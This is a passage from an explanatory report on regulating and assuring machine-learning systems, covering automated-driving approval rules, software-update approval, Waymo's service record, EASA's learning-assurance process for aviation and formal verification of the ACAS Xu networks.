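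For the shuttle, a run of 3,000 clean approaches gives 95% confidence in claim 1.1, and about 5,000 would give 99.3% after only a few more weeks on the test track. The difficult part is justifying the assumption behind both figures, that the volunteers behaved like real patients and visitors, because further approaches with the same volunteers don't make it more certain. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the "calculus of confidence" is still a research topic. In many situations, they expect engineers to deal with the defeaters until none seems significant, and then to describe their confidence as "adequate".

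Some researchers want to keep the numbers but update them while the system is in service. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses safety performance indicators to adjust the confidence in an argument. Subjective logic records uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief, so it distinguishes a claim with little data from one with evenly balanced evidence. It is unclear how many engineers would use such a method. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases and found a gap between the methods researchers propose and what practitioners need.

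## How driverless vehicles are approved and watched in service

WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations, adopted two rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The rules apply to systems that do all the driving within a stated operational design domain, starting at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over. Both are built around the safety case. Under one, a maker cannot get its vehicle approved unless its safety case convinces a public authority.

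### One set of requirements, two legal forms

WP.29 adopted the requirements twice because its members work under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, whose members mostly use type approval and include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they accept one another's approvals, whereas a Global Technical Regulation is a template that each country decides whether to write into its own law. A country that finds it cannot do so tells WP.29 why in writing, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

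The June vote established No. 26, though the regulation has no legal effect in a country that hasn't adopted it. No. 185 can't take effect until governments have had six months to object, according to the formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, it will take effect when that period ends, no earlier than the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had said the framework was expected to enter into force in roughly a month.

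Under mutual recognition, one authority assesses the safety case on behalf of many. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether the powers in one paragraph of No. 185 also belong to an authority that receives another country's approval. The British delegate replied that the paragraph applies only to the authority that grants the approval. So if the Dutch authority approves a car, Japan relies on the Dutch assessment of the safety case, though its own authority might have judged it differently.

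### What the maker has to show

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The law firm Sidley summarizes the clauses of the January draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Experts changed some of the clauses on fallback and data recording before the vote, so the adopted wording may differ.

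A **safety management system** is an organisation's audited procedures for finding, controlling and monitoring safety risks over a product's life. According to Sidley, it has to cover development, production, deployment and the period afterwards, with regular internal and external audits. If a taxi maker's test logs show that its cars brake late for cyclists at night, the auditor has to find out who receives those logs, who can stop a release because of them, and whether anyone ever has. A good audit result is evidence about the company, but a well-run company can still build a detector that misses cyclists.

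The manufacturer has to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and has to show that its simulator is credible. If the real car needs 21 metres to stop on a dry road and 30 on a wet one, the simulator should produce similar figures. If engineers have checked the simulator against real driving only on dry roads, a million simulated kilometres on wet roads provide very little evidence of how the car will behave on them. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests when they doubt the evidence.

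The top claim of the safety case must be that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Inside Global Tech adds that regulators will audit the maker's analysis of scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. The audit gives regulators a chance to catch scenarios the maker missed, such as the man with the mattress, but they can only catch those they think of themselves.

The requirements on driving behaviour are short and set no numerical limits. One in the January draft reads "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Much therefore depends on how terms are defined. In May 2026, the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". The experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviours among the things a system must handle. Some asked whether cars would have to respond to insects under the proposal, and the experts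 postponed the question to a later meeting.

After release, the maker must monitor its vehicles' performance, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and revise its hazard analysis accordingly. Each vehicle must store data about its automated driving in a standard format that investigators can retrieve. These duties come close to making the safety performance indicators of a good safety case a legal obligation, but the maker still does most of the monitoring.

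The drafters already expect to revise this part. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, a clearer division of duties between manufacturers and operators, and more measurable classes of reportable occurrences in October 2026. The working group has asked for authority to amend both rules in at least two rounds, with final drafts due by January 2029.

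### The competent and careful driver

Both rules require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. No such person exists to be tested, so the maker has to define one. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed passage for the official guidance that calls for makers to explain how they determine and apply the concept. The passage allows methods based on a reference driver, on behaviour, or on a combination of the two, without ranking them.

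The choice of reference driver can decide whether a driverless car passes a safety comparison. Suppose a child runs into the road ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and every car brakes at 7 m/s². A reference driver who reacts in one second needs about 28 metres to stop, and one who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 35. Both reaction times are defensible, but a driverless car that needs 32 metres does worse than the first driver and better than the second.

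A behavioural method might compare the car with what a careful driver would have done before the child appeared. Next to a school, that driver would probably have slowed to 30 km/h, and could then stop in about 17 metres even with the slower reaction. By this measure, a car that passes the school at 50 km/h falls short however fast its computer is. Under the guidance, makers should also select and process data on real drivers carefully, which matters because a large sample includes drunk drivers.

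The benchmark is still useful because it rules out the defence that a particular machine could not have avoided a crash that an ordinary good driver would have avoided.

### More detail in China, less in the United States

China helped draft the global rule. In January 2026 its delegate described a national regulation based on that draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. China published this regulation, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. It covers cars, buses and trucks with level 3 or 4 systems, and applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

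According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the rules, when a level 3 user doesn't respond to a request to take over, the vehicle must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop safely at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights, and nobody can reactivate the system until the powertrain has been restarted. A technician can check most of this on a test track by ignoring the request. The test would not show how often the car will need to stop, which is the kind of question a safety case has to answer.

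| Rule | Legal force | Main way of judging the system | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Binds countries that apply it | An approval authority reviews the safety case and audits | End of January 2027 at the earliest |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Template for national rules | The same requirements, with an assessor that each country chooses | Established on 24 June 2026 |
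| GB 44721:2026 | Mandatory in China | Requirements based on the global draft, with more detail | New types from July 2027, all types from July 2028 |
| US federal standards | Bind makers, but none covers automated driving as such | The maker certifies its own vehicle | Amendments in progress |

The United States supports the global rule but is unlikely to copy it. Sidley notes that federal law requires motor vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, which suits a stopping distance much better than a judgement about an argument. Makers therefore certify their own vehicles against standards that mostly concern equipment, and many of those standards assume a driver. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) lists the rules on lighting, wipers, defrosters and gear selection among those it plans to amend for vehicles without manual controls. Meanwhile it grants exemptions, and all the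 purpose-built vehicles that Zoox runs on American roads operate under one.

The brake standard shows how little such amendments deal with the driving itself. On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that have no manual controls (Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The required stopping distances would stay the same, but for driverless cars they would be measured from when the driving system sends its electronic brake command, instead of from when a foot applies force to the pedal. A taxi that fails to notice pedestrians, and so never sends the command to brake for them, could therefore still pass the test.

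On the same day, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed programme that would have come closer to assessing how the vehicles drive. Companies could have volunteered to report and disclose information about their systems and undergo an independent assessment, in exchange for possible exemptions. The agency concluded that few would take part. The carmakers' alliance, quoted by Crowell & Moring, thought the reporting burden would outweigh the benefit for most applicants. The National Safety Council wanted the programme to be mandatory. Low participation was always likely in a voluntary scheme, because the companies with the weakest evidence had the least reason to join.

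Federal supervision of driverless vehicles mostly happens after they are on the road. Makers must report certain crashes, under requirements that NHTSA has recently streamlined, and the agency can order recalls. This lets makers improve their software quickly, but it also means they discover some defects only after people have been hurt.

### When a software update needs approval

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates to type-approved vehicles. An authority audits the maker's system for managing updates, issues a certificate with an expiry date, and also approves the vehicle type. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the British approval authority VCA, describes the process as audit-based, with interviews as well as documents.

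For each update, the maker itself has to assess whether the approval is affected. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) lists what it must consider:

- whether entries in the information package, the file behind the approval, need to change;
- whether test results no longer cover the vehicle after the modification;
- whether any change to the vehicle's functions will affect its type approval.

The maker also records the purpose of the update, the systems it may affect, whether the maker sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation. If the update affects the existing approval, the authority may extend that approval instead of repeating the approval process.

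A new music player triggers none of these conditions. It is less clear whether a retrained pedestrian detector does. The file may still describe it correctly, since the camera, the code and the stated function are the same. Read strictly, the condition on test results applies to every retraining, because the tests used a model that the car no longer runs, but a looser reading limits it to retraining that makes the old results misleading. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises WP.29's advice that updates must not "significantly" modify certified functions unless certification resumes.

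Suppose one pedestrian in ten is a child. The old detector misses one adult in 1,000 and one child in 500, while the new one misses one adult in 2,000 and one child in 200. Overall misses fall from 11 to 9.5 in every 10,000 pedestrians, so the maker could correctly report an improvement, even though the car would miss children two and a half times as often. Whether the change counts as significant depends on whether anyone measured children separately. The strict reading is safer for trained models, and fast automated retesting would make it less burdensome.

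In-service learning fits the regulation even less well. Glama's copy of *UN R156* defines a software update as a "package" used to upgrade software to a new version, including a change of configuration parameters. A car that adjusts its own parameters on the road receives no package. The regulation also provides for identification numbers that represent the software relevant to each approval, but these would stay the same while the car's behaviour changed. Nothing in the procedure would require anyone to check whether the approval still holds after such a change.

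Even ordinary software updates are hard to approve once a car has an owner. WP.29 now lets makers apply for new approvals covering software on vehicles already registered, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to write this into 13 regulations. The Netherlands doubts that this approach fits the principles of type approval, since one type could end up with several approvals and become hard to trace. A document GlobalAutoRegs summarises suggests separating "live" approvals for new vehicles from "legacy" ones for cars in use.

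Delegations also disagree over the audits. In September 2025, several opposed automatic recognition of one another's certificates for update management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). Their opposition is awkward for No. 185, which relies on a similar audit. The Commission's October proposals include recognition of safety management certificates.

### The debate over learning on the road

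The motoring federation FIA took the most restrictive position in the UN forum. FIA Region I's *Will AI Controlled Automated Vehicles Be Safe for Road Users?* (2023), a presentation to UN regulators, includes the line "Self-learning functions in operation not allowed". In the same slides, the federation asks that anything a system learns from its driver be resettable, so it evidently accepted some learning, perhaps of a preferred following distance.

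It met little resistance. The carmakers' expert had already agreed with FIA about online learning in September 2022, when the expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, said that AI software must be frozen and tested before deployment. In May 2023, the ITU expert advised the working party to consider a general ban on online learning in automotive products. He pointed out that map updates could also harm performance. France welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it. Canada preferred requirements that don't depend on the technology, and the American expert had questioned whether AI needed regulating at all.

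No ban followed, but in June 2024 WP.29 adopted considerations on AI, which cover updates, after downgrading the text from a draft resolution to guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, it then set up a working group on AI, partly because approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how makers develop such software. According to that group's draft reference document, regulated safety systems do not learn in the field, and retraining creates a new version that must be assessed again under No. 156.

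The statement describes what makers do but doesn't prohibit anything, and the document would be guidance even when finished. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's April 2026 draft acknowledges that current rules may need evaluation to deal with testing and updating AI. Neither Sidley nor Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, mentions a clause on in-service learning in the June rules. A maker that wanted its cars to learn on the road would more likely have trouble with the safety case, which would have to justify behaviour the cars hadn't learned yet.

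FIA's ban would be simpler to enforce and would burden makers little today, because they already freeze their driving models. But the ban would have to define what it covers. A ban on changing any parameter in use would prohibit a controller from adjusting its gains for a heavy load, while a ban on changing only neural network weights would allow a frozen model to act on stored notes. A requirement that no untested behaviour reach the road would fit both cases better, though it is harder to check.

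### What Waymo's service record shows

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, runs the service with the longest public record. It operates in the United States, so its cars reached the road without the kind of approval that No. 185 requires.

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than comparable human drivers would have had.

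City streets produce more crashes per mile than rural roads, so the human figure in a study like this has to come from similar driving. Human crash figures also usually come from police records, which miss many minor crashes, so analysts correct for that. The gap is large enough that it would remain even if the human figure were substantially wrong. If a correction had inflated that figure by half, removing it would reduce the 100 crashes to about 67, and Waymo's 18 would still be 73% fewer. Waymo analysed its own record, which is a good reason for outside researchers to repeat the work, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a difference of this size.

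The result is strong evidence that the service, as Waymo has run it, injures fewer people than the driving it replaces. It doesn't settle whether the cars meet the UN benchmark of a competent and careful driver, because such a driver would also beat an average that includes tired, drunk and distracted drivers. It provides little evidence about deaths, which are so rare that human drivers would cause only a few over the same distance. The mileage also covers successive software versions, so it is better evidence of how well the company develops, tests and restricts its cars than of how safe the current version is.

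On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. A week later, it was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

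Injury rates do not include this event because nobody was hurt. But workers behind a closure depend on drivers obeying it, and a car that drives around a police vehicle might do so again when people are on the other side. This is why it matters which kinds of occurrence makers must report under the UN rules. If they had to report only crashes, an authority would learn of a case like this from its own police. Tying permission to an operational design domain was also useful here, because California could remove the freeways without stopping the service. Excluding construction zones in advance might not have helped, since the cars would still have had to recognise the closure.

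Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by 30 November, one of them still without a fix. The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety, because a company that examines its logs carefully will find more defects than one that doesn't. Recalls do show a drawback of running one software version across a fleet, because the maker can only restrict the cars or accept the risk until engineers have a tested remedy.

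When a defect can be fixed with new software, an American maker can install it across the fleet without waiting for an authority to approve it. Under UN Regulation No. 156, the maker would first have to assess whether the change affects the vehicle's approval. That could delay a needed repair, but it would also allow time to check whether the repair makes anything else worse.

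## How aviation assures a trained model

Makers of airliner software, unlike American carmakers, must satisfy a regulator before their software goes into use. They usually follow DO-178C, which requires them to trace every piece of code to a requirement. Nobody can do that for the parameters of a neural network, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants makers to trace and check the data and the training instead. It calls this *learning assurance*, meaning planned activities that show a trained model's data, training and performance meet its requirements.

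In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA adds that the model must generalise (perform adequately on data it has not seen) and be robust in all foreseeable conditions. Applicants can use the paper as guidance until formal rules exist. It applies learning assurance to the trained model and to the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Existing standards cover the rest of the aircraft.

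### The W-shaped process

Aircraft engineers draw development as a V. They work down the left side from the needs of the whole aircraft to the requirements for each part, then up the right side, testing each level against its requirements. EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean added a second V for learning, which makes the drawing a W. The steps below follow the report on their second joint project, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). The report's example is a camera system that detects other aircraft. The figures used here are illustrative.

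Suppose the system must warn a pilot about a light aircraft 3 kilometres ahead. If the two aircraft fly towards each other at 50 metres per second each, they meet in 30 seconds. In an image 4,000 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, an 11-metre wingspan at that distance takes up about 14 pixels. The engineers can turn the pilot's need into a requirement on the model, such as finding 97% of aircraft that are at least 14 pixels wide, in daylight and good visibility. They then have requirements for the model that trace to the aircraft's requirements, and a statement of the conditions in which the model must meet them.

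In data management, the developers collect and label images and divide them into three sets. They train on one, use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and hold back the third for testing. As evidence, they record where the images came from, how accurate the labels are, and how well the images cover the stated conditions. They should put all the images from one flight in the same set. Images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so if one went into training and the other into the test, the model would be tested on something it had in effect already seen.

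Before training starts, the developers also write a plan that sets out the performance measures, the network designs to try, how to choose between them, and the training hardware and software. This makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards. They then alternate training with validation until one model is left, and keep enough records to show how that exact version was produced, from raw images to final parameters. These records let engineers look for the cause of an anomaly, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The three work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, and they describe EASA's objectives from the applicant's side.

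The developers next verify the learning by running the chosen model on the test set. They get an error rate, an estimate of how far that rate will hold on new images, and a list of failures. The engineers who assess the whole system's safety need to know if, for example, the model often misses white gliders against cloud.

The trained model then has to move from a data centre to a small computer on the aircraft. Developers often round its parameters to save memory and time, which can change a borderline result from "aircraft" to "no aircraft". They have to document each conversion and show that it has not degraded the model's behaviour. They then check speed, memory use and accuracy again on the aircraft's hardware. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, if that hardware later changes, developers need to analyse which checks to repeat.

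Finally, an independent reviewer goes back to the data to confirm that the developers used each set as planned and that the images represent the conditions in the requirements. The reviewer might find that 30 test flights also appear in the training set, or that no image shows a low sun. Ordinary system testing then completes the W, for example by flying the camera towards a real light aircraft.

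This gives an assessor an unbroken trail from the pilot's need to the model, but the link between the training data and the model is statistical. The assessor can find out why an image is in the training set, but not which parameters it changed or what those parameters now do.

### What a test result guarantees

One of EASA's objectives calls for quantified bounds on generalisation. Suppose the camera system misses 200 aircraft in 10,000 test images, which is 2%. The true rate could be higher, because the test images might have been easy ones. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how much higher:

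```
true error ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )
```

Here *n* is the number of independent test images and δ is the chance of being wrong that the developers accept. With 10,000 images and δ = 5%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so the true miss rate is at most 3.2% with 95% confidence. This is just above the 3% allowed by the requirement to find 97% of aircraft, so the model fails. A formula designed for counting rare errors gives a limit of about 2.3% from the same test, so the model passes. Both formulas are valid, so the developers should choose one before they see the result.

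The guarantee also assumes that the developers tested one model. If they test 1,000 models and keep the best, some of its success will be luck. Replacing 1/δ with 1,000/δ in the formula allows for this and widens the margin to 2.2 points. The formula cannot allow for engineers who look at the missed aircraft, retrain the model to find them and run the same test again, because the test images have then influenced the training. Cima and colleagues warn that repeated use of the test set can invalidate the guarantee unless developers control it carefully.

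The formula also requires the images to be independent. At ten images a second, 10,000 images come from 17 minutes of flying, perhaps with only a few other aircraft in view. If they show 50 separate encounters, it would be safer to use 50 as the sample size, which gives a margin of 17 percentage points. The formula applies only if the aircraft will fly in conditions like those of the test, so a test on images from a Swiss summer gives no limit on the error rate under a low winter sun in Norway.

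Developers can instead calculate an upper bound on the error rate from the training results and the complexity of the model, without a separate test set. For large networks, this bound is often useless because it is above 100%. EASA ran a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find usable methods for generalisation, representative data and robustness.

EASA acknowledges in its concept paper that no accepted method is available yet for some of the objectives that apply to the most critical functions. At first, the agency will therefore not accept supervised models, which learn from examples labelled with the right answer, for functions at levels A or B, the two strictest aviation software levels. It will accept unsupervised models, which learn from unlabelled data, only for level D functions.

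In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (2024), NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues list the kinds of evidence that matter for static networks trained offline, but they too leave open how much evidence an assessor should demand at each level of criticality.

### EASA's 2025 proposal

On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), the consultation was to last three months. EASA wrote the proposal's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

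EASA classifies AI by how authority is divided between the machine and the person using it.

| Level | Who decides and who acts | In NPA 2025-07? |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | The AI supplies information (1A) or supports a choice (1B), and the person decides and acts | Yes |
| 2: teaming | The AI can decide and act automatically, under a person's full oversight, in cooperation (2A) or closer collaboration (2B) | Yes |
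| 3: advanced automation | The AI decides and acts with a person safeguarding it (3A) or with no supervision (3B) | No |

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers both supervised and unsupervised learning. The proposal deals mainly with assistants and supervised partners. An aircraft that flew itself the way a driverless taxi drives itself would be at level 3. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez reports that EASA expects no approvals at levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050.

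Some pilots think even level 2 goes too far. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and that regulators should avoid rules that could seem to grant AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. Level 2 gives AI some authority, since the system may act before the pilot has agreed to the particular action. EASA's safeguard is that the pilot can override the system at any time, which helps only if the pilot notices the mistake soon enough.

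EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these general specifications to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields. A paper by EASA (2026) for a September conference lists the agency's recent AI work but includes neither that proposal nor an opinion, the formal text EASA sends to the European Commission before a rule becomes law. The specifications are therefore still a proposal.

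Guidance has moved faster, and on 3 June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds level 3 AI, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge), and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards).

### ED-324/ARP6983 and the American route

EASA's objectives don't specify how a maker should meet them. EUROCAE and SAE are jointly writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that is meant to do this. It also uses a W-shaped process, followed by DO-178C and its hardware equivalent once the trained model is ready to be built into the aircraft.

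Agreement on the standard has been hard to reach. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, according to the joint committee's slides for an FAA meeting (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE has since moved the target to the end of the year. The delay matters to EASA, which told the industry it was worried that the standard might not be ready in time to support its rulemaking.

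The first edition will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, and only for functions that the safety assessment puts at level C or below, which excludes levels A and B. SAE International and EUROCAE say these limits are meant to contain the risk of a new technology, and they plan to cover more techniques in a second edition.

Supervised learning is the easiest kind to assure because every test image has a right answer, so the developers can count the errors and calculate a bound on the error rate. A controller that learned by trial and error to land in a crosswind has no labelled answer for each movement of the rudder. The developers have to judge whole landings, and a small change early in a landing affects everything that follows. Freezing the model matters because the committee treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect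 and not qualified. That classification only makes sense if the software stays the same.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes part in the committee, but has started with individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed replacing an algorithm with a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot and needs much less computation. The company chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence to require with little risk to flights. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, training data and test results, and the two sides agreed in writing on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

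Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report FAA concern that the draft standard emphasizes the development process over the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the model itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. The concern is reasonable, because a team could document every step of developing the warehouse cart's tiny network and the cart could still run into crouching workers. But measurements of the finished model depend on the test data, so the FAA's approach also needs checks on the data.

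### Compressing the ACAS X tables

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. For the newer generation, ACAS X, designers calculated the best advice for a vast number of situations in advance and stored it in tables that the system uses in flight. The drone version, ACAS Xu, can also advise turns.

The ACAS Xu tables are too large for much of today's certified avionics. In a Stanford University prototype, neural networks of less than 3 megabytes replaced more than 2 gigabytes of tables. Training was unusually simple because the tables already contained the right answer for every entry. But an aircraft is nearly always between two entries, where the network might do something that neither entry would suggest.

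In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford tested the prototype with Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about every possible input in a given range. Each internal unit in the prototype's networks, like the two in the warehouse cart's network, outputs either zero or its input. This means that once Reluplex has fixed which units output zero, the rest is simple linear algebra.

For the cart, there are only three cases to solve: objects below 1 metre tall, between 1 and 2 metres, and above 2 metres. Solving them shows that the cart stops only for objects between 1.3 and 2.35 metres tall. A program asked to prove that the cart stops for everything over 1 metre would therefore return a counterexample, such as the crouching worker at 1.2 metres, even if no one had thought of crouching.

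The ACAS Xu prototype had 45 networks of 300 units each, and 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids most of them by ruling out large groups at once. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties and got three kinds of result:

- **Proved.** For example, in the 42 networks they tested for this property, an aircraft directly ahead and approaching never led the network to advise "clear of conflict".
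- **Disproved.** When the other aircraft was far above or below, and the previous advice had been a gentle left turn, the network should have continued that advice or cleared the conflict. Reluplex found a situation in which it did neither. In nearly all the networks they tested for another property, a distant and much slower aircraft could make "clear of conflict" the worst-rated option, when it should never have been.
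- **Undecided.** Some checks ran out of time.

A counterexample of this kind shows that the network breaks a rule its designers expected it to follow, and gives them the exact input to investigate, but it doesn't mean that two aircraft would collide. The proofs are also limited, because each covers a single piece of advice, while a real encounter involves a series of them and a pilot who may respond late. The program also can't check a property that nobody wrote down.

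Later researchers combined the network with a much smaller table, an approach called Safety Net. The developers compare the network with every entry in the original tables and store the correct values for the entries it gets wrong. If the tables had 100 million entries and the network got 1% wrong, the aircraft would carry the network and a list of 1 million corrections. The combination matches the original tables at every entry, so no statistical bound is needed at those points. This works only because a complete table of right answers exists, which is not the case for what a camera might see.

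### Defining where the network has to work

Proofs and tests both need a defined range of inputs to cover. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (2026) set out a method for defining that range and tried it on an open research version of ACAS X. EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions the whole system faces and "operational design domain" for those faced by the part containing the trained model.

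The method starts with a description of who will use the system and how, and then lists the operating conditions for the whole aircraft, including altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and climbs or descents of up to 5,000 feet per minute. The developers then work out which inputs each network needs. The network for vertical advice needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. If one climbs and the other descends, both at the maximum rate, that difference can change by 10,000 feet in a minute. Since the network covers at most the next 60 seconds, its input range is 10,000 feet above or below.

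An earlier domain for the same problem, from EASA's MLEAP project, had only six quantities, such as distance, angle and speed. The German list for horizontal advice is nearly three times as long. It includes how fast the aircraft can turn, which matters because the best advice for an aircraft that turns quickly may be useless to one that turns slowly. It also specifies that the other aircraft is an aeroplane. Without that entry, the training data could include or omit helicopters and still fit the domain.

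Werner and colleagues judged that their method fully met eight of the eleven EASA requirements they considered and partly met the other three. One of these three concerns how often each condition occurs. EASA asks for these frequencies because a generalisation bound depends on them, but the researchers left most of them blank, to be filled in once the training data is final.

Their tables have two other limits. The format gives each quantity its own range and cannot express combinations, so the domain includes an aeroplane at 66,000 feet with no forward speed. The tables also set pilots' reaction time to zero, a figure the researchers took from earlier studies. Collision-avoidance designers usually allow about five seconds for a pilot's first response, and in that time an aircraft that should be climbing at 1,500 feet per minute loses 125 feet of separation. A real product would need a realistic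 reaction time.

Makers normally develop collision-avoidance software for airliners to level B. A neural network doing that job would therefore fall outside both EASA's initial limit and the first edition of ED-324, even if it were frozen and trained on labelled examples.

### Why aviation excludes in-service learning

EASA told Halldale that certified systems may not learn during operation "at this stage". Makers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled and documented change, with monitoring to detect falling performance. The British military regulator similarly recommends that early uses of machine learning rely on models that remain fixed after training (MAA, 2025). The FAA is also starting with fixed models, which it calls "learned AI".

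Much of this caution comes from the W-shaped process. If a model kept learning in service, every parameter change would make the evidence from that process outdated, as it would in a safety case. The camera system would also be training on whatever it saw in flight, without labels or an independent check.

Collision avoidance is another reason not to let each aircraft learn on its own. Two aircraft on a collision course have to make compatible moves, so each relies on the other to behave as designed. If one had learned from its own flights that a late, gentle turn was usually enough, that might be true on its usual routes but dangerous when it met an aircraft whose system was designed for an early one. Testing every pair of individually trained aircraft would be impossible.

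Critics object that these rules exclude useful systems. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a South African study based on a review of standards and interviews with experts, finds the current guidance fragmented and often limited to uses with little autonomy. It proposes continuing assurance after a system enters service, by detecting drift and overseeing retraining. A retrained model would still have to go through a release step before use.

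The best argument for letting a controller learn in flight is that it might help a pilot whose aircraft has suddenly been damaged, for example by losing part of a wing. The controller would learn the aircraft's new behaviour within seconds, which was the idea behind the neural network on NASA's modified F-15. Offline retraining is too slow for this, but it can deal with slow changes, such as a new type of drone that the camera rarely detects, because the maker has weeks to respond.

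Frozen models can do some of this work. A maker can train a network in simulation on thousands of kinds of damage and give it the aircraft's recent responses as an input. The network then behaves differently after the aircraft loses part of a wing, but its parameters stay the same, so the maker can test it in advance. It may still fail on damage unlike anything in the simulations, but nobody could have tested an in-service learner on that damage either. Excluding in-service learning therefore seems a reasonable trade-off for now, at least for airliners with a crew and conventional controls to fall back on.

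The other restrictions probably limit makers more. They rule out frozen controllers trained by reinforcement learning, and frozen networks for the most critical functions, although a maker could test both before release. EUROCAE plans a report by June 2027 on how reinforcement learning would fit with ED-324, but its list of planned documents has no title on learning in service.

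## The argument that a fixed approval cannot cover a learning system

Aviation rules out in-service learning mainly because an approval depends on evidence about one particular model. The same reasoning applies to cars, robots and medical devices. It has four premises:

1. An approval rests on evidence about one version of a system.
2. Learning makes a new version.
3. Evidence about the old version does not by itself support the new one.
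4. Gathering enough new evidence takes longer than the interval between changes.

If all four premises are true, a system that keeps learning is always running a version that nobody has enough evidence for, so a one-time approval can't cover it. The argument applies most directly to in-service learning, in which the parameters might change every minute. It also applies to offline retraining if the maker releases new versions quickly enough.

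### Approving the organisation instead of the product

An authority could approve the manufacturer instead of the vehicle. It would check that the manufacturer tests every version properly and can stop a bad one, then leave decisions about individual versions to the manufacturer. UN Regulation No. 156 already works partly this way, because the manufacturer judges whether an update affects the approval.

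The best evidence for this approach is the low injury rate of Waymo's service across several software versions. Waymo (2026) reports that this record covers 270 million driverless miles.

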